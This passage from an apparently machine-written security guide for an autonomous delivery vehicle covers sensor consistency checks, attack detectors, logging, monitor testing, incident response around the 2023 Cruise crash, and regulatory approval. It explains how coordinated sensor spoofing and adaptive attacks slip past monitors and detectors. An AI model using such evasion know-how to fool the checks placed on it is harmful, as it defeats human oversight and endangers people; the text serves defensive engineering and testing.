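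A detector whose alarms are usually false can still be useful if checking them takes little effort. The operator should also consider local conditions. For example, a spoofing alarm is more likely to be genuine near a port that has recently had satellite interference than elsewhere.

### Consistency checks between sensors

A consistency check compares two measurements that should agree. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) uses one to compare messages from other vehicles with what a vehicle's own sensors detect. An attacker who can falsify both will pass the check. The false objects that Khan and Hasan simulated in matching camera and LiDAR data would pass a similar check.

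*Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* suggests using sensors that an attacker can't reach in the same way, or hardware that proves nobody has altered a sensor's output. Such hardware would not stop false laser light, and neither would digital signatures. The study adds that ISO/SAE 21434 covers sensor integrity but does not specify technical measures for detecting an attack.

A monitor can catch most random errors and still miss the ones an attacker would choose. Suppose the planner uses the average of the camera's and LiDAR's distances to a pedestrian, and the monitor checks the difference between them. Adding 4 metres to the LiDAR distance changes the average by 2 metres and the difference by 4. Adding 2 metres to both distances also changes the average by 2 metres but leaves the difference unchanged, so the monitor cannot detect it.

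*Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) measured this weakness on data from a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensor channels. The detector caught 82.8 per cent of random changes to one channel. The study then examined combinations of one to four channels, each paired with a prediction that an attacker might want to change. In 64.7 per cent of these pairs, an attacker could change the prediction slightly without being detected.

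The detector used only eight combinations of the 85 features calculated from the channels. A version that used all 85 had no complete blind spot. Two neural-network detectors had none either, but attacks designed to change a prediction while leaving as little evidence as possible still exposed at least 24 vulnerable cases in each test. The percentages come from industrial equipment and don't apply to a vehicle, but a delivery vehicle's monitor could have the same kind of blind spot.

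Some consistency checks use physical laws instead of a second sensor. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) presents one for an attack in which a roadside mirror reflects the LiDAR's own pulses onto a real object. The LiDAR then reports a copy of that object behind the mirror. The attack costs tens of dollars, and pulse fingerprinting can't detect it because the pulses are genuine.

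The defence searches for large flat surfaces and for points that appear to lie behind them. A mirror is opaque, so it would hide any real object behind it. Two reflections in the mirror also make the phantom darker than its surroundings. On nine recordings of real attacks, the defence removed 96.3 per cent of the phantom's points and kept 99.99 per cent of all other points. In simulation with Autoware, the vehicle stopped for the phantom in all 20 runs without the defence and in none of the 20 runs with it.

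Bouferroum and colleagues also attacked their own defence with full knowledge of its settings. When they made the phantom about twice as bright, the defence removed 89.3 per cent of the phantom's points in the real recordings, and the simulated vehicle still did not stop in any of ten runs. This is encouraging, and the defence may have worked because an attacker can't change the path that reflected light takes. But the researchers brightened the points in the data instead of building a brighter target, and their study did not cover curved or moving mirrors, hidden objects or bad weather.

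The check also delays points from suspicious directions. It holds them back until it has examined several scans, so they reach the driving software 0.73 seconds after their scan. The delivery vehicle would travel 7.3 metres in that time. About 95 per cent of a scan passes without this wait, but the team needs to test what happens when a real pedestrian is in the other 5 per cent.

### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

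An unfamiliar-input detector, also called an out-of-distribution detector, scores how much an image differs from those a model normally handles. Engineers often set the threshold so that the detector flags 5 per cent of ordinary images. At ten images a second, the delivery vehicle's detector would raise 1,800 false flags an hour, so a flag would need support from other evidence.

*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines three signals from an image classifier: the overall strength of its outputs, how easily its answer could change, and whether the answer stays the same when the image is flipped or cropped. On average, the combined score separated attacked from ordinary images better than all 15 comparison methods. However, at a threshold that flagged 5 per cent of ordinary images, it caught only 6 to 13 per cent of attacked ones. A monitor can therefore separate the two groups well overall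 and still detect few attacks at the threshold a vehicle would use.

Gursoy and Mansard then designed an attack to fool both the classifier and the detector, changing each pixel by at most 4 steps out of 255. It succeeded on 86 to 99 per cent of the images, depending on the classifier. They conclude that their method is not robust to attackers who know about the detector. The tests used ordinary photographs and gave the attacker full knowledge of the system, so a roadside attacker would probably do worse.

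High model confidence is not reliable evidence that an image is normal. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered images until people could hardly recognise them, but the classifier still gave its original, correct answer with almost complete confidence. Two detectors based on the classifier's outputs caught none of these images. A third, which measured how far each image's features inside the network were from those of the training data, caught all of them until an adaptive attack reduced its detection rate to zero.

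*AD²* (2026) proposes a detector that compares each camera frame with the previous one and labels it as normal or as one of three known attacks. The team would also have to test such a detector on other attacks, because it might mislabel unknown ones.

Monitors of a model's decisions can fail in the same way. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tested a monitor that checks whether a robot's actions match its written plan. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, the monitor scored 0.996 against a simple attack that swapped an object in the plan, but 0.493 against an adaptive version. It also performed poorly when the attack altered the image, probably because a robot that misreads a scene can still follow its plan consistently. The delivery vehicle's planner monitor has the same weakness if it receives the same false list of obstacles as the planner. It should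 get at least some of its data directly from the sensors.

### What to log and how long to keep it

Investigators need enough data to replay an attack and explain why the monitor did or did not detect it. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary NIST draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), advises organisations to log detection thresholds and other settings in use while a model runs. Without the threshold, an investigator can't tell whether a sum of 7 should have triggered the alarm.

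Storing all the raw sensor data is impractical. Suppose the camera and LiDAR together produce 2.5 megabytes per cycle, at ten cycles per second. That is 90 gigabytes an hour, or 360 terabytes a day for 500 vehicles that each drive for eight hours. A one-kilobyte summary of each cycle would take 144 gigabytes a day for the whole fleet. A year of summaries would take about 53 terabytes, less than one-sixth of one day's raw data.

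The vehicle can keep the last two minutes of raw data in a three-gigabyte buffer and save them when an alarm sounds. Two minutes is the length of the longest spoofing attack in the test requirement. Recordings triggered only by alarms will contain few of the attacks that the monitor missed, so the vehicle should also save raw data after a collision, a near miss or a customer complaint, and at a few random times each day.

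The retention periods in this table are examples. Each depends on how long an attack could go unnoticed, and local law may require a different period.

| Record | Keep for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data from two minutes before an alarm to 30 seconds after | Until the investigation closes | Replays the attack; also shows passers-by, so long storage harms privacy |
| Summary of each cycle: detections, fused result, innovations, monitor scores, processing time, planner decision | One year | Reveals patterns across the fleet and slow changes |
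| Versions and hashes of the software, models, maps and calibration files, with all thresholds | Life of the vehicle | Shows exactly what was running |
| Source and labels of each training image | Two years after the last model trained on it leaves service | Traces a backdoor to its origin |

Operators need to keep training records for a long time because poisoning works slowly. A poisoned image recorded in March might enter a new model in June and affect a vehicle in October. If the operator deletes its labelling records after six months, nobody will be able to find out which contractor's login was used to change the image's label.

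An intruder may try to alter the logs. Megas and colleagues suggest protecting them from tampering. The vehicle can add a hash of the previous entry to each new one, so that a later change breaks the chain. It can also copy the latest hash to a separate server every few minutes. It should also record time from an internal counter, because a satellite spoofing attack can change the clock.

### Testing the monitor before deployment

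A monitor needs to be tested both with and without attacks. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* describes a study that reported a low false-alarm rate for its detection method but included no spoofed signals, so the result does not show whether the method can detect an attack.

The team should set each threshold on different data from those used to build the detector. Borji warns that using the same data for both can make the false-alarm rate look lower than it is. The team can then keep the thresholds fixed and measure false alarms on new streets, including wet roads, glass buildings and places with poor satellite reception. To be reasonably confident that false alarms occur no more than once in 1,000 hours, the team needs about 3,000 hours without a false alarm.

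For the tests with attacks, the team can replay recordings from the track and the red-team exercise, then repeat the most dangerous attacks live. It should report how often the alarm sounds early enough to prevent harm, because an alarm that detects every drift, but only after a wheel has left the lane, would still score 100 per cent in an ordinary detection test. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the monitor gives a timely alarm in at least 95 per cent of attacks, the team needs 59 attacks with no late or missed alarms.

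The red team should know the alarm thresholds and try to cause as much harm as possible without triggering an alarm. It can't try every combination of sensors, so Chebolu and colleagues rank combinations by how little evidence an attack would reveal for each unit of harm. Ten checks in this order found a median of four real failures, compared with none in random order and two when cases were ranked by how close they already were to the alarm threshold. Ranking combinations by how strongly they affect the prediction is simpler and also found four, so a team could start with that method.

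An attacker can also target the monitor. The DoD guide warns that an attacker may send inputs that make monitoring more expensive. Someone who triggers a false alarm every day could also train the operator's staff to ignore the alarm. A defence that deletes suspicious data needs a test in which a real person stands close to a phantom, to measure how much of the person's data it deletes. In such a test, MirrorGuard removed at most 7.2 per cent of the points from a simulated pedestrian.

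The team should run all the monitors together on the vehicle's computer, because each one uses processing time that the driving software may need. MirrorGuard alone takes an average of 59 milliseconds per scan, and the vehicle's cycle lasts 100 milliseconds. The team should also repeat the tests after updates, since a new detector can change the normal range of every score the monitor uses.

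## Planning the response to an incident

When a monitor raises an alarm, the vehicle's software has to act within seconds. People then have to decide what to do about the other 499 vehicles in the fleet, usually before they know the cause. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, NIST's current guide to the subject, advise organisations to write down who has the authority to disconnect or shut down equipment. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, makes one incident commander accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline. The delivery company might divide the decisions like this:

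| Time after the alarm | Decision | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 seconds | Slow down, stop or ignore a sensor | The vehicle's software |
| First minute | Whether the vehicle may move again, and whether to call an ambulance | Remote operator |
| First 10 minutes | How serious the incident is, and whether to clear other vehicles from the area | Incident lead on duty |
| First hour | Whether to withdraw a software version or stop the fleet | Incident lead, advised by engineers |
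| First day | What to tell regulators, police and the public | Head of legal affairs, using facts from the incident lead |
| Before return to service | Whether the repair works | A safety manager who did not make the repair |

### The machine's first seconds

A fallback mode is the reduced behaviour a system switches to when it can no longer rely on its inputs. The delivery vehicle could slow down, stop in its lane, pull over or continue without one of its sensors. At full braking it stops in two seconds, so a remote operator who takes five seconds to connect will find it already stationary.

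Every fallback mode has its own dangers. A vehicle that stops in its lane may be hit from behind or block an ambulance. Pulling over avoids this but requires accurate estimates of the vehicle's position and surroundings, and those estimates may be what has gone wrong. If false satellite signals have shifted the estimated position by a metre, a manoeuvre planned from it could take the vehicle onto the pavement.

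If the vehicle ignores the satellites, it can't rely on its inertial unit alone for long. With the uncorrected error of 0.1 m/s² used earlier, its position estimate is wrong by half a metre after about 3.2 seconds. That is long enough to stop, but to reach the next side street it needs LiDAR or camera positioning that still works.

An attacker can also trigger a fallback mode on purpose. For example, the attacker at the junction wants the vehicle to make an emergency stop, and an oversensitive monitor would trigger one. The team should therefore test attacks on each fallback mode as well as on normal driving.

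### The Cruise collision of October 2023

A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how a fallback mode can make an accident worse. No attacker was involved. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that the robotaxi company Cruise commissioned. A human driver hit a pedestrian, who ended up in the path of a driverless Cruise vehicle in the next lane. The Cruise vehicle hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), ran over her with a front wheel and stopped.

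The vehicle's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the vehicle began to pull over with the pedestrian trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). It then detected that a wheel was slipping and stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

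The vehicle was pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition, the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The software had lost track of the pedestrian, although a side camera showed her lower legs throughout. Remote operators connected within five seconds, but the vehicle was already moving.

Cruise said publicly that its vehicle "unavoidably struck" a pedestrian. According to Koopman, the company's own technical investigation found that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented contact. He says a brief wait for remote assistance after a collision is justified, even if it holds up traffic. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely.

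After any impact, the delivery vehicle should stay still until a person has confirmed that nobody is under it. There is a case for moving quickly, but a minute's delay does much less harm than moving with someone underneath. Cruise had faced heavy criticism for vehicles that stopped and blocked streets, and Koopman suggests that this may have influenced their design. Staying still also matters for security, because an attack that hides a pedestrian before a collision could leave the software unaware of them afterwards.

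### Attack, fault or unfamiliar conditions

When a vehicle's satellite position looks wrong, the cause may be an attack, a broken receiver or signals reflecting off buildings. Staff can look for these patterns:

| Evidence | Attack | Fault | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles affected | Several near a transmitter, or one that the attacker follows | One, wherever it goes | Most that pass the same place |
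| Start | At any time or place | Often after a knock, repair or update | At the same place or in the same weather |
| A second receiver on the vehicle | Usually shows a similar false position | Works normally | Also performs poorly, but with different errors |
| End | The attacker stops or goes out of range | Someone replaces the part | The vehicle leaves the place |

These patterns can be misleading because attacks and faults can look alike. An attacker who follows one vehicle can cause an error that stays with that vehicle, much as a broken receiver would. A faulty update and a malicious one can both affect the whole fleet overnight.

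A fault, an attack and unfamiliar conditions all make the satellite position unreliable, so the vehicle should stop using it without waiting for an engineer to identify the cause. In the drift attack described earlier, the position error grows by 0.3 metres a second, so a diagnosis that took ten minutes would come far too late. The cause matters later, because a fault has to be repaired in a workshop, an attack calls for collecting evidence and warning others, and unfamiliar conditions call for more testing.

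Staff also need to know what counts as an incident. The definition Nelson and colleagues use covers events that threaten information or information systems "without lawful authority". A printed board at the roadside doesn't change data or break into a system, so people could disagree about whether it is an incident. The delivery company can avoid this disagreement by starting its response whenever the vehicle behaves dangerously or a monitor confirms an alarm, whatever the cause.

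The next step is triage, which means deciding how serious each incident is and which to handle first. Nelson and colleagues suggest weighing factors such as the importance of the affected equipment, the effect on operations and how easily the organisation can recover, rather than taking incidents in order of arrival. The delivery company should consider injury and spread across the fleet first.

Cruise initially graded its collision as minor and took two hours to raise the grade to the highest level. More than an hour before that change, contractors at the scene had noticed blood and signs that the vehicle had moved. The delivery company should give any contact with a person the highest grade at once and lower it later if the facts support that.

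### Containment across the fleet

Containment means stopping an incident from spreading. During a position spoofing attack, the incident lead can keep other vehicles out of the affected area. A malicious update can affect vehicles anywhere, so the lead has to freeze the update server and stop every vehicle running that version.

Stopping 500 vehicles wherever they are could block streets across a city. Unless it is dangerous for them to keep driving, it is better to send them in groups to parking places or the depot. The stop command also needs protection, because an intruder could use it to halt the fleet. One authorised person should be able to stop the vehicles, but restarting them should require two.

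Cruise kept its fleet running after the collision, and its chief executive called the event extremely rare. Koopman argues that a company should suspend operations after an event this serious. But if a company suspended operations after every alarm, an attacker with a cheap jammer could shut it down. The plan should therefore call for suspending all operations only after a serious injury or when a problem could affect every vehicle.

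Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how long each containment measure should last. An emergency workaround might have to be removed within hours, and a temporary one within two weeks. They also describe diverting an intruder into an isolated system to watch what the intruder does, and warn that the delay can be dangerous. The delivery company might do this with a copy of its update server, but it can't let an attack on a moving vehicle continue in order to observe it.

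### Evidence

CoSAI advises making forensic copies, including copies of the model's parameters, before containing an incident. This advice suits a server better than a vehicle in traffic. The delivery vehicle has to stop first and automatically save its two-minute buffer of raw sensor data while stopping.

Staff should then save the software versions, calibration file, remote operator's messages and raw data from the satellite receiver. They should photograph the street before anyone removes a suspicious sign or board, note the light and weather, and keep the object. Koopman found no mention of Cruise having a methodical way to preserve evidence beyond downloading the vehicle's data.

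Evidence also has to reach the people making decisions. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated Cruise's response to the collision for the company, which filed the firm's report with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). The report found that the full video of the collision was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system notified staff only at 6:28 a.m., after all the vehicle's other data had uploaded. A contractor had taken more than 100 photographs and videos at the scene. The database could show who had opened it, but not who had looked at those files.

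### Choosing a repair

The quickest repair is rarely the best permanent one. The times in this table are rough examples:

| Repair | Time needed | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Block an input | Minutes | The vehicle loses information it needs |
| Change a threshold | Hours, including replay tests | More false alarms or more missed attacks |
| Roll back to an older version | Hours to a day | Old faults return, and the older model may also contain a backdoor |
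| Retrain the model | Weeks | New errors elsewhere, or poisoned training data |

In the earlier example where each obstacle sensor misses 5 per cent of pedestrians, the two-of-three rule misses about 0.7 per cent. If the operator switches off one sensor but still requires two detections, the vehicle misses a pedestrian whenever either remaining sensor does:

1 − 0.95² = 0.0975

That is nearly 10 per cent, about 13 times the original rate. If the company has to block an obstacle sensor, it should also reduce the vehicle's speed or take it off the road.

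Lowering an alarm's threshold can overwhelm the staff with false alarms. The fleet drives 4,000 hours a day. For each direction monitored, the earlier estimate gives about one false alarm every three days with the drift alarm's threshold at 8, and about 930 a day with it at 4.

Before rolling back, engineers should check the stored version for tampering, as Nelson and colleagues recommend for anything used in a restoration. According to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025), the coalition published guidance on signing models alongside its response framework. A valid signature, like a hash, doesn't show that the model was clean to begin with.

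Retraining can address a weakness in the model itself, and CoSAI suggests using material from incidents in later adversarial training. Using this material gives the attacker some influence over the training data. Someone who knows that the company retrains on every reported failure could stage failures to poison the next model. Engineers should check incident recordings as carefully as data from an outside supplier.

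### Returning to service

A week without incidents doesn't prove that a repair works, because the attacker may have stopped trying. CoSAI recommends trying to reproduce the attack and then restoring service in phases. Suppose a sticker pattern made the vehicle miss a stop sign in 30 per cent of approaches. If the repair had no effect, the chance of nine successful stops in a row would be about 4 per cent, so that result would suggest that the repair has helped. Showing that the vehicle meets the original requirement would still take the 300 or so approaches calculated earlier.

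The company could return five vehicles to service first and watch them closely. A major change, such as a retrained detector, also needs new approval before the rest of the fleet receives it.

### What Cruise told regulators

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. According to the investigation Cruise published, staff planned to show the full video and let it "speak for itself". In three meetings, internet problems probably prevented officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud.

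Cruise's written report that day to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, also left out the dragging. A second report, ten days after the collision, omitted it too, although Cruise had by then given NHTSA the video. California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless operation on 24 October. Cruise's report to NHTSA on 2 November was the first of these reports to mention the dragging.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. Koopman recommends assuming that the published reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

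Ten months after the law firm's report, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes the agreement, which included a $500,000 fine and a new safety compliance programme. The charge is hard to reconcile with the firm's more lenient conclusion about intent.

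The delivery company's first report should state the worst fact it knows, in words, and list what it doesn't yet know. If a report turns out to be wrong, the company should correct it immediately instead of waiting for the next deadline.

### Reporting deadlines

Several laws may apply to one incident, each with its own trigger:

| Rule | What could trigger it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's crash-reporting order, as amended in June 2025 (US) | A serious crash involving a driverless vehicle | 5 days |
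| CIRCIA, a 2022 law on critical infrastructure (US) | A major cyber incident at a company the law covers, once its final rule takes effect | 72 hours |
| NIS2, a 2022 cybersecurity directive (EU) | A significant incident at a courier company above a certain size | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later |
| GDPR, the 2016 data protection law (EU) | Theft of street images that identify people | 72 hours |
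| United Nations Regulation No. 155 (applies in the EU) | Attacks found by a vehicle manufacturer's monitoring | At least once a year |

The EU deadlines are those in the laws as first adopted. Nelson and colleagues warn that notification rules change frequently, so before the vehicle enters service, the head of legal affairs should confirm which rules apply, and then check them regularly. A spoofing attack that causes no crash might not trigger the NHTSA order but could still fall under a cybersecurity law.

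### What the response frameworks add

The NIST guide, SP 800-61 Revision 3, replaced a 2012 edition that treated incident response as a separate activity for a specialist team. The new version makes it part of everyday risk management and involves leaders, lawyers, suppliers and equipment owners. It leaves out detailed procedures because they change too quickly and vary too much between organisations. Its advice on monitoring the physical environment covers people entering secure areas and tampering with access controls, but not false laser light or false satellite signals.

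CoSAI offers more detail on AI, including roles, records to keep and sample playbooks, but its response plan covers only language models, systems that retrieve documents for them, and AI agents. It mentions altered sensor data and a taped road sign only as brief examples. Many of its containment measures, such as filtering prompts or clearing a model's memory, don't apply to a pedestrian detector.

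In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a collaboration playbook for AI security incidents. It helps companies share information voluntarily with the agency and with one another, so that a warning from one operator can protect others. It does not cover how to stop a vehicle safely. NIST's preliminary AI profile, by Megas and colleagues, has tables on response and recovery. DoD's *Pathway to AI Readiness* asks only whether an organisation has procedures for AI-specific security incidents. The operator of a sensor-based machine still has to write its own rules for the first few seconds of an incident.

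### A one-page plan for position spoofing

This example uses the drift alarm described earlier, with a low threshold for slowing down and a higher one for stopping.

| Step | Action |
|---|---|
| Alarm sum above 4 | The vehicle slows to 5 m/s and stops using satellite positions, but keeps recording them. It steers using LiDAR positioning and the camera's view of the lane. |
| Alarm sum above 8, or above 4 with uncertain LiDAR positioning | The vehicle brakes gently in its lane, turns on its hazard lights, saves its raw data and calls the remote operator. It does not pull over. |
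| First minute | The operator checks every camera and calls emergency services if anyone may be hurt. After an impact, the vehicle stays still until someone at the scene has checked underneath. |
| First 10 minutes | The incident lead grades the incident, looks for similar alarms and keeps other vehicles at least 1 kilometre away. If the lead doesn't answer within two minutes, the deputy takes over. |
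| First hour | Engineers copy the receiver data, software versions and messages. The head of legal affairs lists the reporting deadlines and contacts the police and the radio regulator. |
| Repair | Vehicles don't use satellite positions in the affected area. Engineers change a threshold only after replaying both attacked and normal journeys. |
| Return | The team repeats the attack through a cable. The safety manager and incident lead must both agree before five vehicles return for a day, followed by the rest. |

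Braking at 2 m/s² from 5 m/s takes 6.25 metres and gives drivers behind more warning than an emergency stop. On streets where tall buildings often disturb the signal, the vehicle should rely on LiDAR positioning from the start. Otherwise it would stop there repeatedly even when there is no attack.

### Testing the plan with a drill

CoSAI recommends a discussion exercise every quarter. The delivery company could add a live drill once a year, on a closed site, with three vehicles and a night shift that doesn't know the scenario:

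1. The first vehicle receives slowly drifting positions through a cable, the second has a loose antenna, and the third replays a recording from a street of tall buildings.
2. The first vehicle stops after touching a soft dummy, which lies partly underneath it. The organisers tell only a contractor at the scene.
3. Ten minutes later, the incident lead becomes unreachable.
4. The legal team has one hour to write a first report to the regulator.

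The organisers should record whether each vehicle stayed in its lane, whether the first one remained still, how long the news about the dummy took to reach the deputy, and whether the report mentioned it. Staff have to take safe action while the causes are unknown, but they don't have to identify all three within ten minutes.

The organisers should also note which steps people skipped. At least one person told Cruise's investigators that staff had abandoned the company's response playbook because it was "too manually intensive". If the night shift can't complete a step in time, the company should automate it, shorten it or assign more people to it.

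## Deciding whether to deploy

By the end of the drill, the delivery company has results from model tests, simulation, the track, the red-team exercise and the monitors. Someone now has to decide whether the vehicle may drive on public streets.

Test results show how often an attack works, but not how often anyone will try it. Under the earlier assumptions, stickers on stop signs affect an expected two vehicles a year. If the vehicle misses 1 in 100 altered signs, the company can expect one missed stop in 50 years, and if it misses 30 in 100, about three every five years. But two vehicles a year is a guess, and news of one successful attack could raise it. It is safer to hold the vehicle to its failure limit regardless, and to use the guess only to decide which weakness to repair first.

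### What a clean result shows

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance that it never succeeds in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that would make such a clean result only 5 per cent likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials with no successful attack | Upper bound on the success rate |
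|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For 30 trials or more, 3/n is a good approximation of the bound. A vehicle with a failure rate above the bound would produce a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time. This does not mean that this particular vehicle has a 95 per cent chance of being below the bound.

Repeating a test weakens this protection. Suppose a vehicle misses exactly 1 per cent of altered signs, and the team reruns all 300 approaches after each failed test without improving the vehicle. It has about a 22 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The person making the decision therefore needs to see the results of every attempt.

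Counting video frames as trials makes the sample look larger than it is. The delivery vehicle covers the last 30 metres before a sign in three seconds, and its camera records 30 frames in that time. The frames from one approach share the same sticker, light and road surface, and the vehicle can cross the stop line only once per approach, so each approach is one trial. Ten approaches therefore give a bound of 26 per cent, whereas counting their 300 frames as trials would give 1 per cent. Even ten approaches may be too similar to count as independent trials if they all take place on one sunny afternoon.

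An average failure rate can also hide a much higher rate in conditions that an attacker can choose. Suppose the vehicle misses half of the altered signs in low sun and none at other times, and that low sun affects 1 per cent of approaches. The average is 0.5 per cent, which meets the limit of 1 in 100, and a random sample of 300 approaches would have a 22 per cent chance of containing no failures. An attacker who waits for low sun would succeed in about half of attempts.

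The team therefore needs a separate bound for each condition that an attacker could exploit. If it spreads 300 approaches evenly over ten conditions, it has 30 in each, and the bound for each is 9.5 per cent. The formula gives no bound for an attack the team didn't try, so 300 clean approaches with stickers are not evidence about an attack that uses a projector.

### An assurance case for the delivery vehicle

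An assurance case is a document that states a claim, presents evidence for it and gives the argument that connects the two. For the delivery vehicle, the main claim might be that the attackers in the threat model are unlikely to make it injure anyone on the mapped streets at up to 10 m/s. That claim depends on several others:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The team has found the most harmful attacks (weakest step) | System map, attack trees, adaptive attacks, red-team exercise | Someone invents a better attack |
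| Those attacks rarely cause harm | Simulation, bench and track tests | Too few trials in the worst conditions |
| The tests resemble the streets | Detection and braking distances measured in both places | The streets include light or weather that the tests did not |
| The vehicle runs the software that the team tested | Hashes of the model, map and calibration files | Someone changes a file that has no hash |
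| Monitors and staff limit the harm from other attacks | Timed alarm tests and the incident drill | An attack triggers no alarm |

A team can argue that the tested attacks will rarely hurt anyone after deployment if those attacks rarely worked, the test conditions resembled the streets where the system will operate, and the deployed software is the same as the tested software. Monitoring and incident response reduce the harm from attacks that the team missed.

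The weakest step in the case for deployment is the claim that the team has found the most harmful attacks, because the test results depend on it and no number of trials can prove it. A thorough red-team search supports the claim, and the company can also make the case rely on it less. For example, a lower speed reduces the harm from many attacks, including some that nobody has thought of.

The people who write an assurance case usually want approval, and a weak step is easy to miss in a long document. The company could pay someone outside the project to write down what would make each claim false, then check whether the evidence rules it out. This reviewer might ask, for instance, whether the hashes cover the monitor's thresholds as well as the detector.

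### US defence authorisation

US defence organisations need authorisation before they deploy an AI system. The July 2025 DoD guide requires full authorisation for the computers and software that host a model. The model itself gets a narrower assessment, and its evidence, including test results and records of changes, goes into the same file. An authorising official then decides on the whole system.

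If engineers can't fix a serious weakness before deployment, the official can refuse authorisation or approve the system with a written justification that describes the residual risk. A system without adequate evidence can receive only a limited authorisation with conditions.

The guide lists evasion attacks, poisoning and access through the physical environment among the threats. It makes penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system, a priority for both models and their host computers. It also calls for checking protections against supply-chain threats by testing in realistic conditions with an active opponent. But it doesn't specify a set of adversarial examples, a number of trials or a pass mark, and it says there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" to how much evidence is enough. The Department of Defense's *Risk Management*, a checklist for organisations adopting AI,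 includes a question about regular stress tests but doesn't define them.

This flexibility lets an official weigh the mission against the risk, and an armed force may reasonably accept a risk that a delivery company should not. It also means two officials could reach different decisions from the same results. The guide does not make officials responsible for a model's performance, though they should consider it when deciding. A detector's vulnerability to stickers could therefore get too little attention if everyone treats it as a performance problem.

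In September 2025, the Department of War (2025), as the department now calls itself, announced a new five-phase approach to cybersecurity risk. It plans to include tests based on known threats and to reuse assessments across systems. In July 2026 it still listed the AI guide among its current documents. The guide requires checking that reused evidence meets the needs of the new use. For example, a robot tested in a desert would need new sensor tests before it worked in a forest.

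### Vehicle approval under UN Regulation 155

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), issued by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires a manufacturer to hold a certificate for its cybersecurity management, valid for up to three years, and to get separate approval for each type of vehicle.

Before approval, the manufacturer must complete an "exhaustive" risk assessment and "appropriate and sufficient testing" of its protections. It gives the authority a description of the tests and their results. The authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle, alone or with the manufacturer. It tests a sample of the risks, focusing on those the assessment rated high. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer's assessment or testing falls short.

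The manufacturer's ratings can therefore influence what the authority tests. With the scores used earlier, the tampered update had a risk value of only 2, so an authority that followed the ratings closely might not test it. The regulation allows the authority to also examine risks that are not rated high.

Every manufacturer must consider a standard list of threats, which includes false satellite messages, interference with sensors and tampered updates. The list omits adversarial examples and poisoned training data, but these fall under a general duty to consider any other relevant risk. The protection it requires against sensor interference is security controls on systems that have remote access. These controls would not stop a laser aimed at the LiDAR, so the manufacturer would have to find another protection that does.

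"Sufficient" can mean different things in different countries because each authority sets its own minimum performance levels. The Italian Type Approval Authority (2022), for example, published criteria for assessing and testing vehicles. Authorities must share their methods, and a UN working party can settle disagreements.

The approval system is still changing. OICA and CLEPA's *UN R155* (2026), an industry proposal from June, covers vehicles whose manufacturer holds a management certificate from a different authority than the one approving the vehicle. The approving authority could refuse approval if it received too little information about the manufacturer's cybersecurity management. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* describes an early concept for approving components separately. A LiDAR approved this way would still need tests in the delivery vehicle.

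### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 15* sets out the AI Act's requirement that high-risk AI systems achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their protections must also address data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples. Providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions, but the article doesn't require them to report how often attacks succeed. It sets no test method or pass mark.

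Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret robustness as resistance to accidental causes of failure and cybersecurity as resistance to deliberate ones. They point out that the Act's duties apply to whole systems, while machine-learning research mostly concerns models. A detector's score on altered images is therefore weak evidence of compliance on its own, and Article 15 doesn't specify what would be enough. Nolte and colleagues also note that the Act requires systems to perform "consistently" throughout their "lifecycle" without defining either term.

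Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. The Commission asked for them by April 2025, but delays contributed to a postponement of the rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, applies Article 15 from 2 December 2027 to systems in certain sensitive uses, such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to expect another extension, because the dates don't depend on the standards being ready.

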